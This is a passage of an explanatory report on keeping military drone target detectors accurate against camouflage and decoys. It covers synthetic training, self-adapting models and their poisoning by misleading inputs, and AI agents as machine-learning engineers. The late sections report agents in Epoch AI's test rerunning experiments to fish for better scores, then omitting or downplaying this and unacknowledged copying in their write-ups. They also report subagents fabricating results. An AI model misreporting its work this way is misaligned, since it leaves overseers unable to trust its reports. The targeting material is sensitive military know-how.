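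The researchers also measured errors in their simulation, in which drones glowed almost evenly, while real ones had hot and cool parts. Thermal cameras stretch the contrast of each picture automatically, and the method varies by manufacturer. A detector trained with one manufacturer's camera may therefore lose accuracy when a unit buys a different make, even if the enemy changes nothing.

### Training on disguises before they appear

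The camouflage experiment by Stein and colleagues already tested training a model before real examples of a disguise are available, because the edited pictures that recovered 13 of the 30 lost points contained no real camouflage. But the team had anticipated the disguises it tested, and the image editor could already depict branches and nets.

A control in the same experiment gives a rough idea of how well training on edited pictures protects against camouflage designs that were not in the training set. The researchers covered 20% to 40% of each edited picture with black bars, which look like no real camouflage and so gave the model only general practice with partly hidden vehicles. Strict AP on camouflaged vehicles rose by 6 points, about a fifth of the loss, compared with 13 points for realistic edits. Bars helped least on foliage, where realistic edits had their largest advantage, scoring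 74.2% against 58.6% for bars.

Training a detector on inaccurate synthetic images may make it worse. Neither of the two image-editing models that the team tried could draw multi-spectral camouflage from a description. Training on the models' attempts lowered the detector's score on that camouflage by 4.5 and 8.9 points, and training on bars lowered it by 4.2. Scores varied enough between runs that any one of these drops could be chance, but the score fell in all three cases. It rose above its starting point only after the researchers had adapted the software with 14 real examples, which meant the camouflage was no longer unseen.

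Stein and colleagues trained on all three kinds of camouflage together. Training on two and testing on the third would show more directly how well synthetic training protects against a design nobody anticipated.

A team that had simulated only nets and branches would not have been ready for the striped Russian trucks. Random textures might have helped, because a detector trained on trucks in many random patterns learns to ignore paint and rely on shape. But they would not prepare it for a net that hides the shape. Hofmeijer and colleagues conclude that wider variety does not guarantee robustness, because nobody can anticipate all the variation a detector will meet.

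Training ahead raises accuracy during the retraining delay but doesn't shorten the delay. In the earlier example, a model finds 80% of targets when current and 50% when out of date, a new disguise appears every 14 days, and retraining takes 7 days. Without training ahead, the model finds 65% on average. If training ahead recovers 44% of the loss, as the realistic edits did, the model finds 63% during the delay and the average rises to about 72%. If the team foresees only half of the disguises and training ahead doesn't help with the rest, the average is about 68%.

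An opponent can also use simulation. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* uses image-editing software to design camouflage, in some cases copying the colours and textures of the vehicle's immediate surroundings. An army could test many designs on its own detectors before painting any trucks. Because one working design is enough, the other side has to prepare for all of them.

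### Decoys

A disguise makes a tank look unlike a tank, but a decoy makes something else look like one. Suppose that a share p of the tank-shaped objects in an area are real tanks, that a real tank produces the image x with probability f(x), and that a decoy produces it with probability g(x). By Bayes' rule,

probability that the object is real = p·f(x) / (p·f(x) + (1 − p)·g(x))

More training pictures help a detector estimate f and g. If the decoy is a perfect copy, f and g are equal and the formula reduces to p. When half the objects are decoys, even a perfectly trained detector can then do no better than chance.

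Another sensor can distinguish real tanks from decoys if they differ in something it measures. Suppose that 50 of 100 tank-shaped objects are real, and that a thermal camera finds 40 of the real tanks warm but only 5 of the decoys. Of the 45 warm objects, 89% are real, but drones that attack only warm objects would ignore the 10 cold real tanks. If the opponent then puts a heater in every decoy, only 40 of the 90 warm objects are real, and the thermal camera no longer helps.

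The choice of sensor mattered in an experiment on boats. *When appearance and motion disagree* (Reifschneider, 2026) studied the reverse problem, an uncrewed attack boat disguised as a harmless one. The disguise could pass both a camera and a radar that only checked whether a vessel was there. A third check measured how fast the boat was closing on the site it might attack. In simulated attacks mixed with recorded ship traffic, this check flagged 94% to 95% of boats that posed as pleasure craft and came straight in at 15 to 20 knots, while a check of speed alone flagged 12%. An attacker could avoid both checks by coming in slowly or at an angle, but that gave the defenders more time. Combining the two checks also flagged 12.3% of innocent pleasure craft.

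The closing-speed check worked because an attacking boat has to approach its target. Similarly, a useful check for a tank would look for something a cheap copy cannot easily do, such as drive or leave track marks. A parked tank does neither while the drone watches, although it may have left marks when it arrived.

Ukraine's defence ministry says its AI can tell real equipment from decoys by shape, surface texture and heat, according to Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine uses AI to guide long-range drone strikes through electronic warfare*. The ministry claims only that this can reduce mistakes, and gives no test results. Shape probably exposes crude decoys, but good inflatable ones copy the outline. Texture would help mainly in the last part of the flight, because rubber and steel are hard to tell apart when a tank is only a few dozen pixels long. Heat is the most promising of the three, although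 a real vehicle left unused overnight may be as cold as a decoy.

Simulation is also worst at reproducing heat. To train a model on heat, a team needs thermal recordings of real vehicles and decoys in different weather and at different times of day. An army can record its own vehicles and inflatable decoys, but not decoys the enemy hasn't built yet.

Decoys are also spreading to other targets. Miller (2026), in *Russia 'uses dummy soldiers' to fool Ukrainian drones*, reported in November that Russia was placing mannequins in trenches. Radio signals can also be faked. Maurin (2026), in *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare*, describes making a fake radio call from a Ukrainian command post in January 2025 because Russian forces were listening. Fake calls can fool a side that uses radio signals to confirm what a camera sees.

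### Who builds the models and checks the pictures

The radar study used ready-made 3D models of the vehicles from the internet, simplifying them where necessary and assigning generic materials to their surfaces. This works for well-known vehicles, but someone has to build the model for a new one.

AI agents can now do part of that work. *BlenderWorld* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 AI models on 223 tasks in the 3D program Blender, some involving vehicles and machinery. The best, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, scored 79.9 out of 100 but met every requirement on only 42.2% of the tasks. Another AI model did the scoring. A common failure was an object that looked right only from certain angles, which is a serious fault when a drone may approach from any direction. In *BlenderRAG* (Rondelli, Pivi and Gabbrielli, 2026), letting the models look up 500 expert-checked examples raised the share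 of AI-written Blender programs that ran from 40.8% to 70.0%.

With diffusion models, software already handles most of the routine steps. Fokkinga and colleagues used one AI model to describe the real photographs, GPT-4 to write new descriptions, FLUX to generate the images and an open-vocabulary detector to place the bounding boxes. They then inspected samples of the result. Stein and colleagues did more by hand. They rewrote the instructions to the image editor until the results looked right, judged by eye how long to train it, and removed faulty images, such as those in which the software had enlarged or deleted a vehicle's gun barrel.

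Software can also measure realism. Liiv and colleagues used a general vision model to calculate the distance between each set of training pictures and their real test pictures. The distance was 160 for cut-outs of the synthetic drones and 84 for cut-outs from other real thermal collections. Real pictures also trained better detectors, but the team had too few datasets to establish that the distance predicts accuracy.

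Much of the remaining checking requires knowledge of the vehicles. A tank crew member could spot a wrong barrel as well as a machine-learning engineer could, and probably better. Engineers still choose the mixture of real and synthetic pictures, which affects the result. In the experiment by Stein and colleagues, increasing the share of edited pictures from a quarter to half raised the adapted version's score on multi-spectral camouflage by 3 points but lowered its score on foliage by 6. A program could try every mixture, but it would need real photographs of each disguise to identify the best one.

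## Experiments on models that adapt themselves in the field

In test-time adaptation, a model changes some of its own settings using the unlabelled pictures it receives after release. No footage would have to go back to a training centre, so this could avoid most of the retraining delay. If it worked against new disguises, an army could keep its models current with very few engineers.

### How a model adjusts itself

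Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, introduced a simple method that much later work builds on. It changes only the network's normalisation layers, which rescale the numbers passing through the network so that later layers receive them in the range they are used to. The method has four steps:

1. The model receives a batch of new pictures, for example 64.
2. Each normalisation layer calculates the mean μ and standard deviation σ of its inputs in this batch, and turns each input x into (x − μ)/σ. An ordinary model would use values of μ and σ stored during training.
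3. The layer multiplies the result by a scale γ and adds a shift β, and the network completes its predictions.
4. The software measures how uncertain the predictions are, then changes every γ and β slightly in the direction that reduces the uncertainty. The new values apply from the next batch.

The scales and shifts make up less than 1% of the model's weights, so the update is fairly cheap. The measure of uncertainty is entropy:

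H = −Σ p log p

Here p is the probability the model gives to a class, and the sum runs over all classes. With two classes and natural logarithms, H is 0.69 when the model gives each class 50%, and 0 when it gives one class 100%.

Wang and colleagues chose entropy because a model's more certain predictions are right more often, and because damage to a picture raises the entropy of the predictions. But the method cannot check whether a prediction is right. For example, a model that distinguishes tanks from trucks might recognize a tank in the open but mistake one under a new kind of net for a truck, and the method would not detect the error.

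| Picture | Probability of "tank" before | H before | Probability of "tank" after | H after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tank in the open | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.90 | 0.33 |
| Tank under a new net | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.20 |

Entropy falls in both rows, so both updates are improvements by the method's measure. The slope of H is ln((1 − p)/p), where p is the probability of "tank", so reducing H pushes each prediction further from 0.5. With a confidence threshold of 0.9, the software would have discarded the wrong label "truck" before the update, when its confidence was 0.80, but would keep it afterwards, at 0.95. All pictures share the same scales and shifts, so correct predictions on other pictures can sometimes move a wrong one back towards the right label. This is less likely when most of the vehicles in view carry the new net.

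### Early gains and later collapse

Wang and colleagues' first results were good. On ImageNet-C, a collection of everyday pictures damaged in 15 ways, such as blur and noise, the method's error rate was 44.0%, compared with 49.9% for a model that only recalculated μ and σ, and 50.2% for a leading model trained in advance to resist damage. On the most heavily damaged pictures in a smaller collection, CIFAR-10-C, the method cut the error rate from 40.8% to 14.3%.

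When a model trained on handwritten digits was tested on photographed house numbers, adaptation raised its error rate from 71.3% to 79.8%. The high starting error does not explain this increase, because the method cut the error rate from 67.2% to 37.3% on another collection of damaged images.

These tests were short. *RDumb* (Press, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) introduced a sequence of 7.5 million pictures in which one kind of damage gradually gives way to another, as when fog turns to rain. It compared published methods with a crude one of its own, which adapts much as Tent does but returns to the original weights after every 1,000 batches. The table gives accuracy on an older test a tenth as long and on the medium-difficulty version of the new one.

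| Method | Shorter test | Longer test |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 18.0% | 17.3% |
| Recalculate μ and σ only | 31.5% | 27.9% |
| Tent | 15.6% | 1.4% |
| CoTTA (learns from an averaged copy of itself) | 34.0% | 7.7% |
| EATA (keeps its weights near the original ones) | 41.8% | 35.4% |
| Reset every 1,000 batches | 46.5% | 38.9% |

All but one of the published methods that learn as they run ended up less accurate than a model that never adapted. The exception, EATA, also did worse than the unadapted model with a different type of network (38.5% accuracy against 42.0%), while the version with resets reached 50.2%.

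CoTTA was designed to prevent this collapse. It uses two copies of the model, a "student" that learns and a "teacher" that supplies the labels. After each batch, the teacher's weights move slightly towards the student's:

new teacher = 0.999 × old teacher + 0.001 × student

*Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (Sójka, Masana and colleagues, 2026) showed that this only delays the problem. The share of the original weights left in the teacher after n batches is 0.999ⁿ, which is 37% after 1,000 batches and less than 1% after 5,000. By then the teacher consists almost entirely of past students, including their errors, and its worse labels produce a worse student. In a test of CoTTA's learning rule on its own, accuracy was 27.3% on one pass through the damaged pictures and 7.9% over 20 passes. With a teacher that never changed, accuracy was 28.8% on one pass and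 31.3% over 20.

Resets and frozen teachers both tie the model to the weights it had at release. This preserves its original abilities but limits how far it can adapt if those weights misclassify a tank under netting as a truck. Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026) argue in *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* that resets at fixed intervals happen regardless of the actual risk of collapse and erase useful knowledge. Their software determines when to reset and which parts of the model to restore.

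An engineer still has to set up the adaptation before release. Sójka and colleagues found that a teacher model that changed very slowly beat a frozen one over 20 passes but did much worse over 100, so the best setting depends on how long the model will run. They describe choosing such settings without labeled data as an open problem.

### Object detection

Most of this research is about classifying whole images. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a review of detectors in new settings, calls test-time adaptation "barely explored in detection". Detectors also have to locate the object, and a wrong box can become a wrong training example.

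Song, Kim and Hwang (*CD-Buffer*, 2026) trained detectors on street pictures taken in clear daytime weather and let them adapt to bad weather. Their method switches off the parts of the network that the weather disturbs most and adds small correcting layers. The table gives loose AP for an unadapted detector, for ActMAD (an earlier method that updates every weight), and for their method.

| Conditions | Unadapted | ActMAD | Song and colleagues |
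|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated fog, 50 m visibility | 21.3% | 39.7% | 44.8% |
| Simulated rain, heaviest | 47.1% | 56.4% | 63.2% |
| Simulated rain, lightest | 69.0% | 64.6% | 73.0% |
| Real fog | 16.5% | 18.4% | 24.5% |
| Real snow | 11.0% | 10.6% | 15.4% |
| Real night | 4.8% | 5.6% | 8.9% |

The gains in simulated fog are large, but in real bad weather even the best method left the detector close to useless, so a unit that expected to fly at night would still need a model trained on night pictures. ActMAD made the detector worse in two of the six conditions. Over ten rounds of fog, each thinning from 50 to 150 metres' visibility, ActMAD's score at 150 metres fell from 64.7% in the first round to 46.7% in the last, below the unadapted detector's 50.5%. The score of Song and colleagues' method also fell, from 69.9% to 63.5%.

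Drone footage is probably harder for self-adapting detectors than street scenes, because most frames contain no target. *Robust Online Aero-Engine Blade Defect Detection via Dual-Alignment Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) describes a similar problem in jet engine inspection. Researchers developed most self-adapting detectors for street scenes or common objects, where the software can learn from plenty of its own detections, but most pictures of engine blades show no defect.

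An alternative is to leave the model unchanged and discard its likely mistakes. *Multiple Distribution Shift* (Ngu, Taparia and colleagues, 2025), a study with US military funding, tested this on simulated drone pictures of a city. A detector trained in clear weather had an F1 of 68% in those conditions and 15% in the worst mixture of rain, snow, fog, dust and leaves. Rules that flagged improbable detections raised its precision in that mixture from 16% to 54% and lowered recall from 14% to 13%, which brought F1 to 21%. Training the detector on just one kind of bad weather instead raised F1 to 31% or 32%. The rules can also go out of date. One example requires the colours inside a box to be green, and a similar rule for army trucks would have rejected the striped ones.

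None of these experiments involved an opponent. *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (Maharana, Mishra and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, covers only changes in how things look, such as fog over a street, which it distinguishes from changes in what a given appearance means. Paint and nets mostly change how things look, although far more selectively than fog does. Decoys change what an appearance means, so greater certainty about how they look doesn't help.

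### Learning from an unbroken stream

Continual learning also updates a model as new pictures arrive, but it uses correct labels. This removes the main weakness of test-time adaptation, though the model can still forget what it learned earlier. Ordinary training shuffles pictures of summer fields, snow and city streets together, so the updates balance one another. In an unbroken stream, hundreds of updates in a row may come from the same snowy field. Each one shifts the weights towards whatever suits that field, and without pictures of city streets to counteract the shift, the model can get worse on them.

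The usual remedy is replay, which means storing some old labelled pictures and mixing them into each new batch. Bayer and colleagues used the same principle when they kept every earlier pattern in the training set. *Learning on the Fly* (2026) applies replay to drones that fly indoors. The pictures need little storage, since 1,000 compressed pictures at 100 kilobytes each would take 100 megabytes. But an enemy who recovered a crashed drone would also recover the pictures and could learn which disguises its model could already recognise.

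Maharana and colleagues note that self-adjusting models usually cannot replay their original training data, because these methods assume that the data are unavailable. When such a model forgets, it loses the general ability that its developers checked before release. It then differs from the version they tested, which matters for any rule that requires new tests after a system changes.

### What an expendable drone can learn

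An attack drone has little time to adapt. One that flies 15 km at 60 km/h is in the air for 15 minutes. At 30 frames a second, it records 27,000 frames, or about 420 batches of 64. If the target is in view for only the last 20 seconds, it appears in 600 frames, or about nine batches. The drone could adjust to the day's light and weather on the way, but it would have almost no time to adjust to a new disguise. Press and colleagues reset their model every 1,000 batches, which would take 36 minutes to record at this frame rate. A small attack drone that started every flight with its original weights would therefore rarely reach the long-run collapse, but it would also keep nothing it had learned on earlier flights.

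Consecutive frames are also nearly identical, which can disrupt methods that expect varied pictures. *TestMate* (Fotiou, Mygdalis and Pitas, 2026) reports that many methods need multiple pictures before they help at all. It proposes an alternative that works from the first frame and changes no weights. A second small model outlines the objects in a picture, and simple rules use the outlines to correct the main model's labels. On street scenes, this raised the average overlap between predicted and true regions from 36.7% to 39.6%, compared with 37.2% for Tent.

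Small processors also limit adaptation. Dong, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *LeanTTA*, tested adaptation for a Raspberry Pi Zero 2W, a computer smaller than a credit card. Tent needed 101 megabytes of memory with batches of 64, more than twice as much as the unadapted model, and the researchers found it impractical on that device. When they fed it one picture at a time, its accuracy on damaged pictures of ten kinds of object fell to 9.8%, about the same as guessing, compared with 76.3% without adaptation. Their own method blends each picture's mean and spread with the stored values, then resets before the next picture. It avoided Tent's loss of accuracy but reached only 79.1%, about three points above the unadapted model. A compressed version ran in 11 megabytes.

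Stronger computers allow more adaptation. *BoTTA* (Danilowski, Chatterjee and Ghosh, 2025) tested methods on a larger Raspberry Pi and an Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer made for AI. With 512 pictures, one method multiplied accuracy by 2.25 while using only 8% more memory on the Raspberry Pi. But many methods struggled with fewer pictures and did not generalise to classes missing from the pictures they had adapted on. A drone that has adapted only on trucks may therefore be no better at recognising a howitzer.

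An attack drone also gets no labels, because it explodes before anyone knows whether the target was real. The explosion destroys its adjusted weights, so the next drone from the same batch starts with the old ones unless the first drone sent back its video.

The share of drones that send back usable video therefore affects the retraining delay. Suppose a unit flies 100 attack drones a day, and one target in ten carries a new disguise. If every drone returns one usable picture of its target, the unit collects 10 examples of the disguise a day and reaches 24 in less than three days. If jamming leaves only 20 drones with a working video link, the unit collects two a day and needs 12 days. Fibre-optic drones have an advantage because their cable carries video until impact unless it breaks.

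### Reusable drones, fixed sensors and fleets

| Platform | Time available for learning | Source of labels | What remains after use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expendable attack drone | Minutes | At most the pilot's mark | Only what it sent back |
| Reusable reconnaissance drone | Hours on the ground between flights | Analysts who review the footage | All recordings, if it returns |
| Fixed camera or microphone | Weeks or months | Other sensors, later reports | Everything, unless it is destroyed |
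| Fleet with a shared model | As long as any drone flies | Any of the above | The shared model |

Reusable drones can bring back their recordings, and a larger computer can train on shuffled, labelled images overnight, so the drones don't need to learn in flight. This is ordinary retraining with a short delay, and it avoids most of the problems of learning from a continuous stream of images.

Fixed sensors have the most time to adapt, so they are the most exposed to collapse in the long run. Danilowski and colleagues recommend that small devices adapt periodically and keep the model frozen in between. If a sensor has a connection, as Zvook's stations do, a central team can send it a new model instead.

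In *AdaptFly* (2025), a well-equipped drone adapts to new surroundings and passes the results to drones with weaker computers. The researchers built a working system with drones and a ground station and compared its pictures in two kinds of weather. Such sharing would let expendable drones benefit from another drone's flight. But it requires a data link, and jamming is often strongest where the new disguises are.

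### Misleading inputs

A self-adjusting model learns from what its camera records, which an opponent partly controls. In *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation* (Wu, Jia and colleagues, 2023), a few malicious pictures in a batch caused errors on other, unaltered pictures. This cannot happen to a frozen model that handles each picture separately. Koziak and Guo (2026) point out in *Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation* that the damage can also last, because a bad update affects later predictions.

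Wu and colleagues assumed an adversary who knew the model's current weights and could read the other pictures in the batch. Su, Li and colleagues (*On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation*, 2024) dropped both assumptions and found that the models were more robust than earlier work had suggested, though still vulnerable. An army would know even less about its opponent's software, but it could place objects where drones fly instead of having to insert files into a computer.

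Researchers have proposed several defences:

- Start from a model trained to resist manipulated pictures, and blend each batch's mean and spread with the values stored in training (Wu and colleagues).
- Ignore uncertain predictions, average the weights over time, and restore some of them to their original values at random (Su and colleagues).
- Use the median of a batch instead of the mean. If five inputs are 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 6.0, the outlier doubles the mean to 2.0 but leaves the median at 1.0.
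- Make several altered copies of each picture, drop the copy that agrees least with the others, and give more weight to the rest (Koziak and Guo).

The researchers tested these defences mainly against small digital changes to pictures. Koziak and Guo's method blurs or smooths every copy of a picture, which weakens such changes, but an inflatable tank still looks like a tank after blurring. Ignoring uncertain predictions would not help either if the model classifies the decoy as real with high confidence. Periodic resets limit how long a bad update can last.

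Shared learning is riskier because one misled drone could spoil the model for the whole fleet. *FedPoisonTTP* (2025) examines this risk for devices that learn together. A fleet could test each shared update on stored pictures before accepting it, but someone would have to choose those pictures and keep them current.

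## What benchmarks and trials show about AI agents as machine-learning engineers

Detectors that adjust themselves in flight have gained little in real bad weather and can reinforce their own mistakes, so a new disguise still requires retraining. AI agents might do that work in place of engineers by writing the training code, starting runs, reading the scores and deciding what to change.

### Routine engineering and invention

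Most retraining is routine engineering. The detector and the training recipe already exist, and someone has to train on new pictures and check that the score has recovered. Invention means finding a method that beats the existing ones. A unit would need it if, for example, ordinary retraining on a new kind of net recovered only half of the lost accuracy. Some work lies in between, because the technique is standard but somebody has to think of using it. One example is mixing background noise into the training clips, which helped Vilhurin and colleagues recover much of the accuracy that Zvook's model had lost.

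It also matters how the work is judged. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, separate tasks that software can score from open-ended questions that an expert has to judge. Software can score routine retraining if someone has built a good test set. It can also score some inventive work, and agents have sometimes beaten people at such tasks. In a 2026 project that Kirgis and colleagues list, agents searched for faster ways to train a small language model and passed the human baseline. An agent can try many variations and use the score to decide which to keep.

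### Seventy-five Kaggle competitions

OpenAI's *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known test of routine engineering. It uses 75 competitions from Kaggle, a website that publishes datasets and scores the models people build with them, in fields such as computer vision, language and signal processing. The researchers estimated that an experienced engineer could produce a sensible solution to 22 of them in under two hours, not counting the time to train models, and to another 38 in two to ten hours.

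The agent receives the description, the data and a computer with one graphics chip, and has 24 hours to train a model and submit predictions without human help. It may not look up solutions or write the predictions from its own knowledge. The benchmark ranks the entry against the people who originally competed and awards medals roughly as Kaggle does. A bronze medal requires a place in the top 40% in competitions with fewer than 100 teams, and in the top 10% in those with 1,000 or more. The table gives average results from 2024.

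| Model | Software around it | Valid entry | Beat the median team | Medal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | AIDE | 82.8% | 29.4% | 16.9% |
| GPT-4o | AIDE | 54.9% | 14.4% | 8.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | AIDE | 51.1% | 12.9% | 7.6% |
| GPT-4o | OpenHands | 52.0% | 7.1% | 4.4% |
| GPT-4o | MLAB | 44.3% | 1.9% | 0.8% |

AIDE, OpenHands and MLAB are scaffolds, programs that run the model's commands, keep its notes and prompt it to continue. AIDE's developers wrote it for Kaggle competitions, and GPT-4o won about eleven times as many medals with it as with MLAB. *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) also found that the same model can perform very differently depending on the scaffold. An army with access to an excellent model would therefore still need someone to choose or build the scaffold.

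Many failures in 2024 were basic. Agents submitted files in the wrong format, although they could check the format as often as they liked, and started programs that overloaded the computer's memory. With the general-purpose scaffolds, they tended to stop early, sometimes within minutes, despite having a full day.

Those scores are out of date. METR, a non-profit that tests AI, estimates the length of task at which a model's success rate falls to 50%, measured by how long a skilled person would need. *Automating AI Research* (2026), from Import AI, the newsletter of Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, reports that this length rose from about 40 minutes for OpenAI's o1 in 2024 to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in 2026. If that carried over to MLE-bench, 60 of the 75 competitions would now be short enough for an agent to have at least an even chance of a sensible solution. *AI R&D-relevant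 model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) adds that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

Results from public competitions may overstate the agents' ability, because a model could have read the winners' solutions during its training. When Chan and colleagues rewrote the competition descriptions to make them hard to recognise, GPT-4o's medal rate fell only from 8.5% to 8.4%, but they give no such assurance about later models. In military retraining, footage of this month's camouflage would be new to any model.

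### Agents that start from a working model

A drone unit would normally fine-tune an existing detector, so tests that begin with a working model or working code are closer to its work. PostTrainBench, a 2026 benchmark that Kirgis and colleagues describe, gives agents a small language model and a fixed amount of time to improve its answers through further training. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 kept stopping before the time was up, and the testers prompted it to continue each time. A simple program can do that prompting, as AIDE did in 2024. In July 2026 OpenAI said its GPT-5.6 Sol had helped with this kind of training for a smaller model, Luna, and had saved researchers several weeks. Kirgis and colleagues point out that OpenAI's 81-page system card doesn't mention this.

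CSR-Bench tests work close to a retraining team's daily tasks. According to *Measuring Data Science Automation* (2025), it gives agents 100 code repositories to get working. For each one, the agent has to install the software, fetch the data and the model, and then train, run and evaluate the model. ML-Dev-Bench has agents improve existing models, including some for image classification and segmentation, which marks the pixels that belong to an object. *FML-bench* (2025) calls ML-Dev-Bench's performance tests relatively simple. RE-Bench, from METR, has seven tasks that agents and human experts do under the same conditions and with the same resources. If agents did much worse than the experts, they probably could not automate the experts' work.

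None of these benchmarks tests whether an agent can repair an object detector after its targets change. The closest evidence is that Yu and colleagues used an automatic recipe to train a detector on 100 datasets without manual tuning. The training step may therefore not need an agent. An agent would be more useful for the steps around it, such as converting new footage to the right format, finding out why a run crashed, or adapting the model to a different chip.

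### Inventing a training method

In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI published a test in which agents had to devise a new method for further training a language model (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Their methods were compared with SDPO, a recent method developed by people in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. The first two agents, GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, had not seen SDPO. Each had 3,000 hours of computing on graphics chips and no internet access.

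On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but it made training much slower. At equal training times it achieved 15%, and even that seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both agents overstated their results in their write-ups. They had repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and their own records show that they recognised this. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's left them out.

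Reporting only the best of several runs would also mislead a unit that retrains detectors. Stein and colleagues saw scores vary by two or three points between identical runs, which fits a standard deviation of about 1.5 points. The best of ten such runs will on average score 1.54 standard deviations, or about 2.3 points, above the mean, so an agent that reported only that run could credit a useless change with a gain of that size. Fixing the number of runs and averaging all of them would remove the error, but someone has to impose that rule and check that the agent follows it.

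Epoch then tested newer models, which had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, so the task was closer to implementing a known method than inventing one. The models still fell short of the original. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by partly rebuilding SDPO, which it did not acknowledge in its write-up. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement the method and gave up after several bad experiments. These failures suggest that a unit could not simply give an agent a new research paper on camouflage and expect a working detector. They do not show that agents would fail at ordinary retraining, because fine-tuning a standard detector is much easier than implementing SDPO.

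### Two unpublished research questions

Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on research that has no fixed score. They gave two agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central question of one paper each, before the papers were public, along with six days, $3,000 worth of model use and extra money for graphics chips. The original authors then graded the agents' papers as if reviewing for a leading conference. On a scale from 1 to 6, the papers received a 2 and a 1, both clear rejections.

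The agents handled the engineering well, reviewing the literature, running hundreds of experiments and managing the computers. In one run, four rented machines kept crashing because of a missing system directory, and the agent found the fault and fixed it. A human had to fix only one problem, a bug in the agents' own scaffold. Nine of the 11 colleagues who answered a question about this beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not resolve.

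One of the two questions, how to detect distribution shift, is close to the needs of a drone unit, though it concerned models that work with tables of data. The agent considered six approaches and dropped all of them within 14 hours, mostly after small tests on artificial data. With more than 100 hours left, it set out to argue that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, who graded the result, called this inference "a huge leap".

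The agents received good advice but used it poorly. They sent their drafts to other AI models for review, and their own reviewer never accepted one in about fifteen rounds. They answered fundamental criticism by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. They also lost track of instructions. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after 5, and both papers exceeded the conference's page limit. During a long run, an agent could similarly forget a standing order to reject any update that does worse on old disguises.

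Kirgis and colleagues' findings on honesty differ from Epoch's. They found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments in their papers. Subagents, to which the main agent delegates work, made up or misreported results five times, and the main agent caught each case. The findings may differ because a negative result was acceptable in a paper, whereas Epoch's agents had a number to beat.

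Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the texts. Some leading members of the team also acknowledge that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. A second run of the question about distribution shift, with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, reproduced nearly all the failures, although Sol found a dataset with a real shift. The team could not test Anthropic's strongest model, Fable 5, because the company had deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research. A company that supplies a model to an army can likewise decide what the model will do.

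Other benchmarks gave similar results for slightly older models. Wu et al. (2026) found in *InnovatorBench* that agents were promising on research that is mainly coding, but impatient and poor at managing resources over long tasks. Zhang et al. (2026) found in *InnoGym* that some agents produced new approaches, but these were too fragile to raise scores much.

### Agents at work inside Anthropic

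AI companies have gone furthest in using agents for machine learning. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes ways to measure how much of the company's research AI carries out. Anthropic estimates that its model Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February.

IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that Claude leads 26% of Anthropic's internal AI research and development work. To get this figure, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from work records, internal messages and other documents of July 2026 and sorted them into a tree of 542 headings. Claude studied how staff and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated AI's involvement from 0 (none) to 5 (full autonomy). AI "leads" at level 4, where it does most of a task from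 a high-level instruction while a person supervises. No task reached level 5. More than 90% of the work reached at least the level at which AI collaborates with people.

The scale comes from Epoch AI, which has its own list of over 60 AI research tasks. Anthropic's ratings are harder to trust than the scale, since the company sells Claude and Claude did the rating. Still, it is informative that Claude rated no task as fully autonomous, because Anthropic has strong reasons to automate its own work and better access to Claude than any army.

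METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's records and interviewing about 15 employees to estimate how much AI speeds up the company's research. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and METR tentatively attributes 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on the analysis. It is unclear how far the speed-up extends to messier work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

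If these figures are taken at face value, the pace doubled and AI accounted for 80% of the increase, so AI multiplied the pace by 1.8. If output grows in proportion to staff, a team of ten engineers could keep its old pace with about six. That is a large saving, but the team would still need engineers. The saving could be larger for a retraining team, whose tasks are more repetitive than frontier research, or smaller if the team's data are in a poor state.

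### Ten steps at 98%

Long jobs magnify small error rates. Suppose that a model update takes ten steps, from fetching footage to sending out the new weights, and that an agent gets each step right 98% of the time. The chance that all ten go right is

0.98¹⁰ = 0.82

so nearly one update in five contains an error. With an update every two weeks, that makes about five faulty updates a year. The chance of a whole year without one is 0.82²⁶, about half a percent.

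The calculation assumes that the steps fail independently, but real errors often share a cause. An agent that misunderstands a labelling rule may choose the wrong footage, label it wrongly and test the model against wrong labels. If each step still succeeds 98% of the time, shared causes concentrate the errors in fewer updates, so more than 82% of updates have no errors. If all ten steps always failed together, 98% would have none. But the faulty updates are more dangerous, because the test that should reveal the error contains it too.

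Automatic retries help with any error that the software notices. Let p be the chance that a step succeeds and q the share of errors that the software notices and retries once. The chance of success becomes

p + (1 − p) × q × p

if the second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first.

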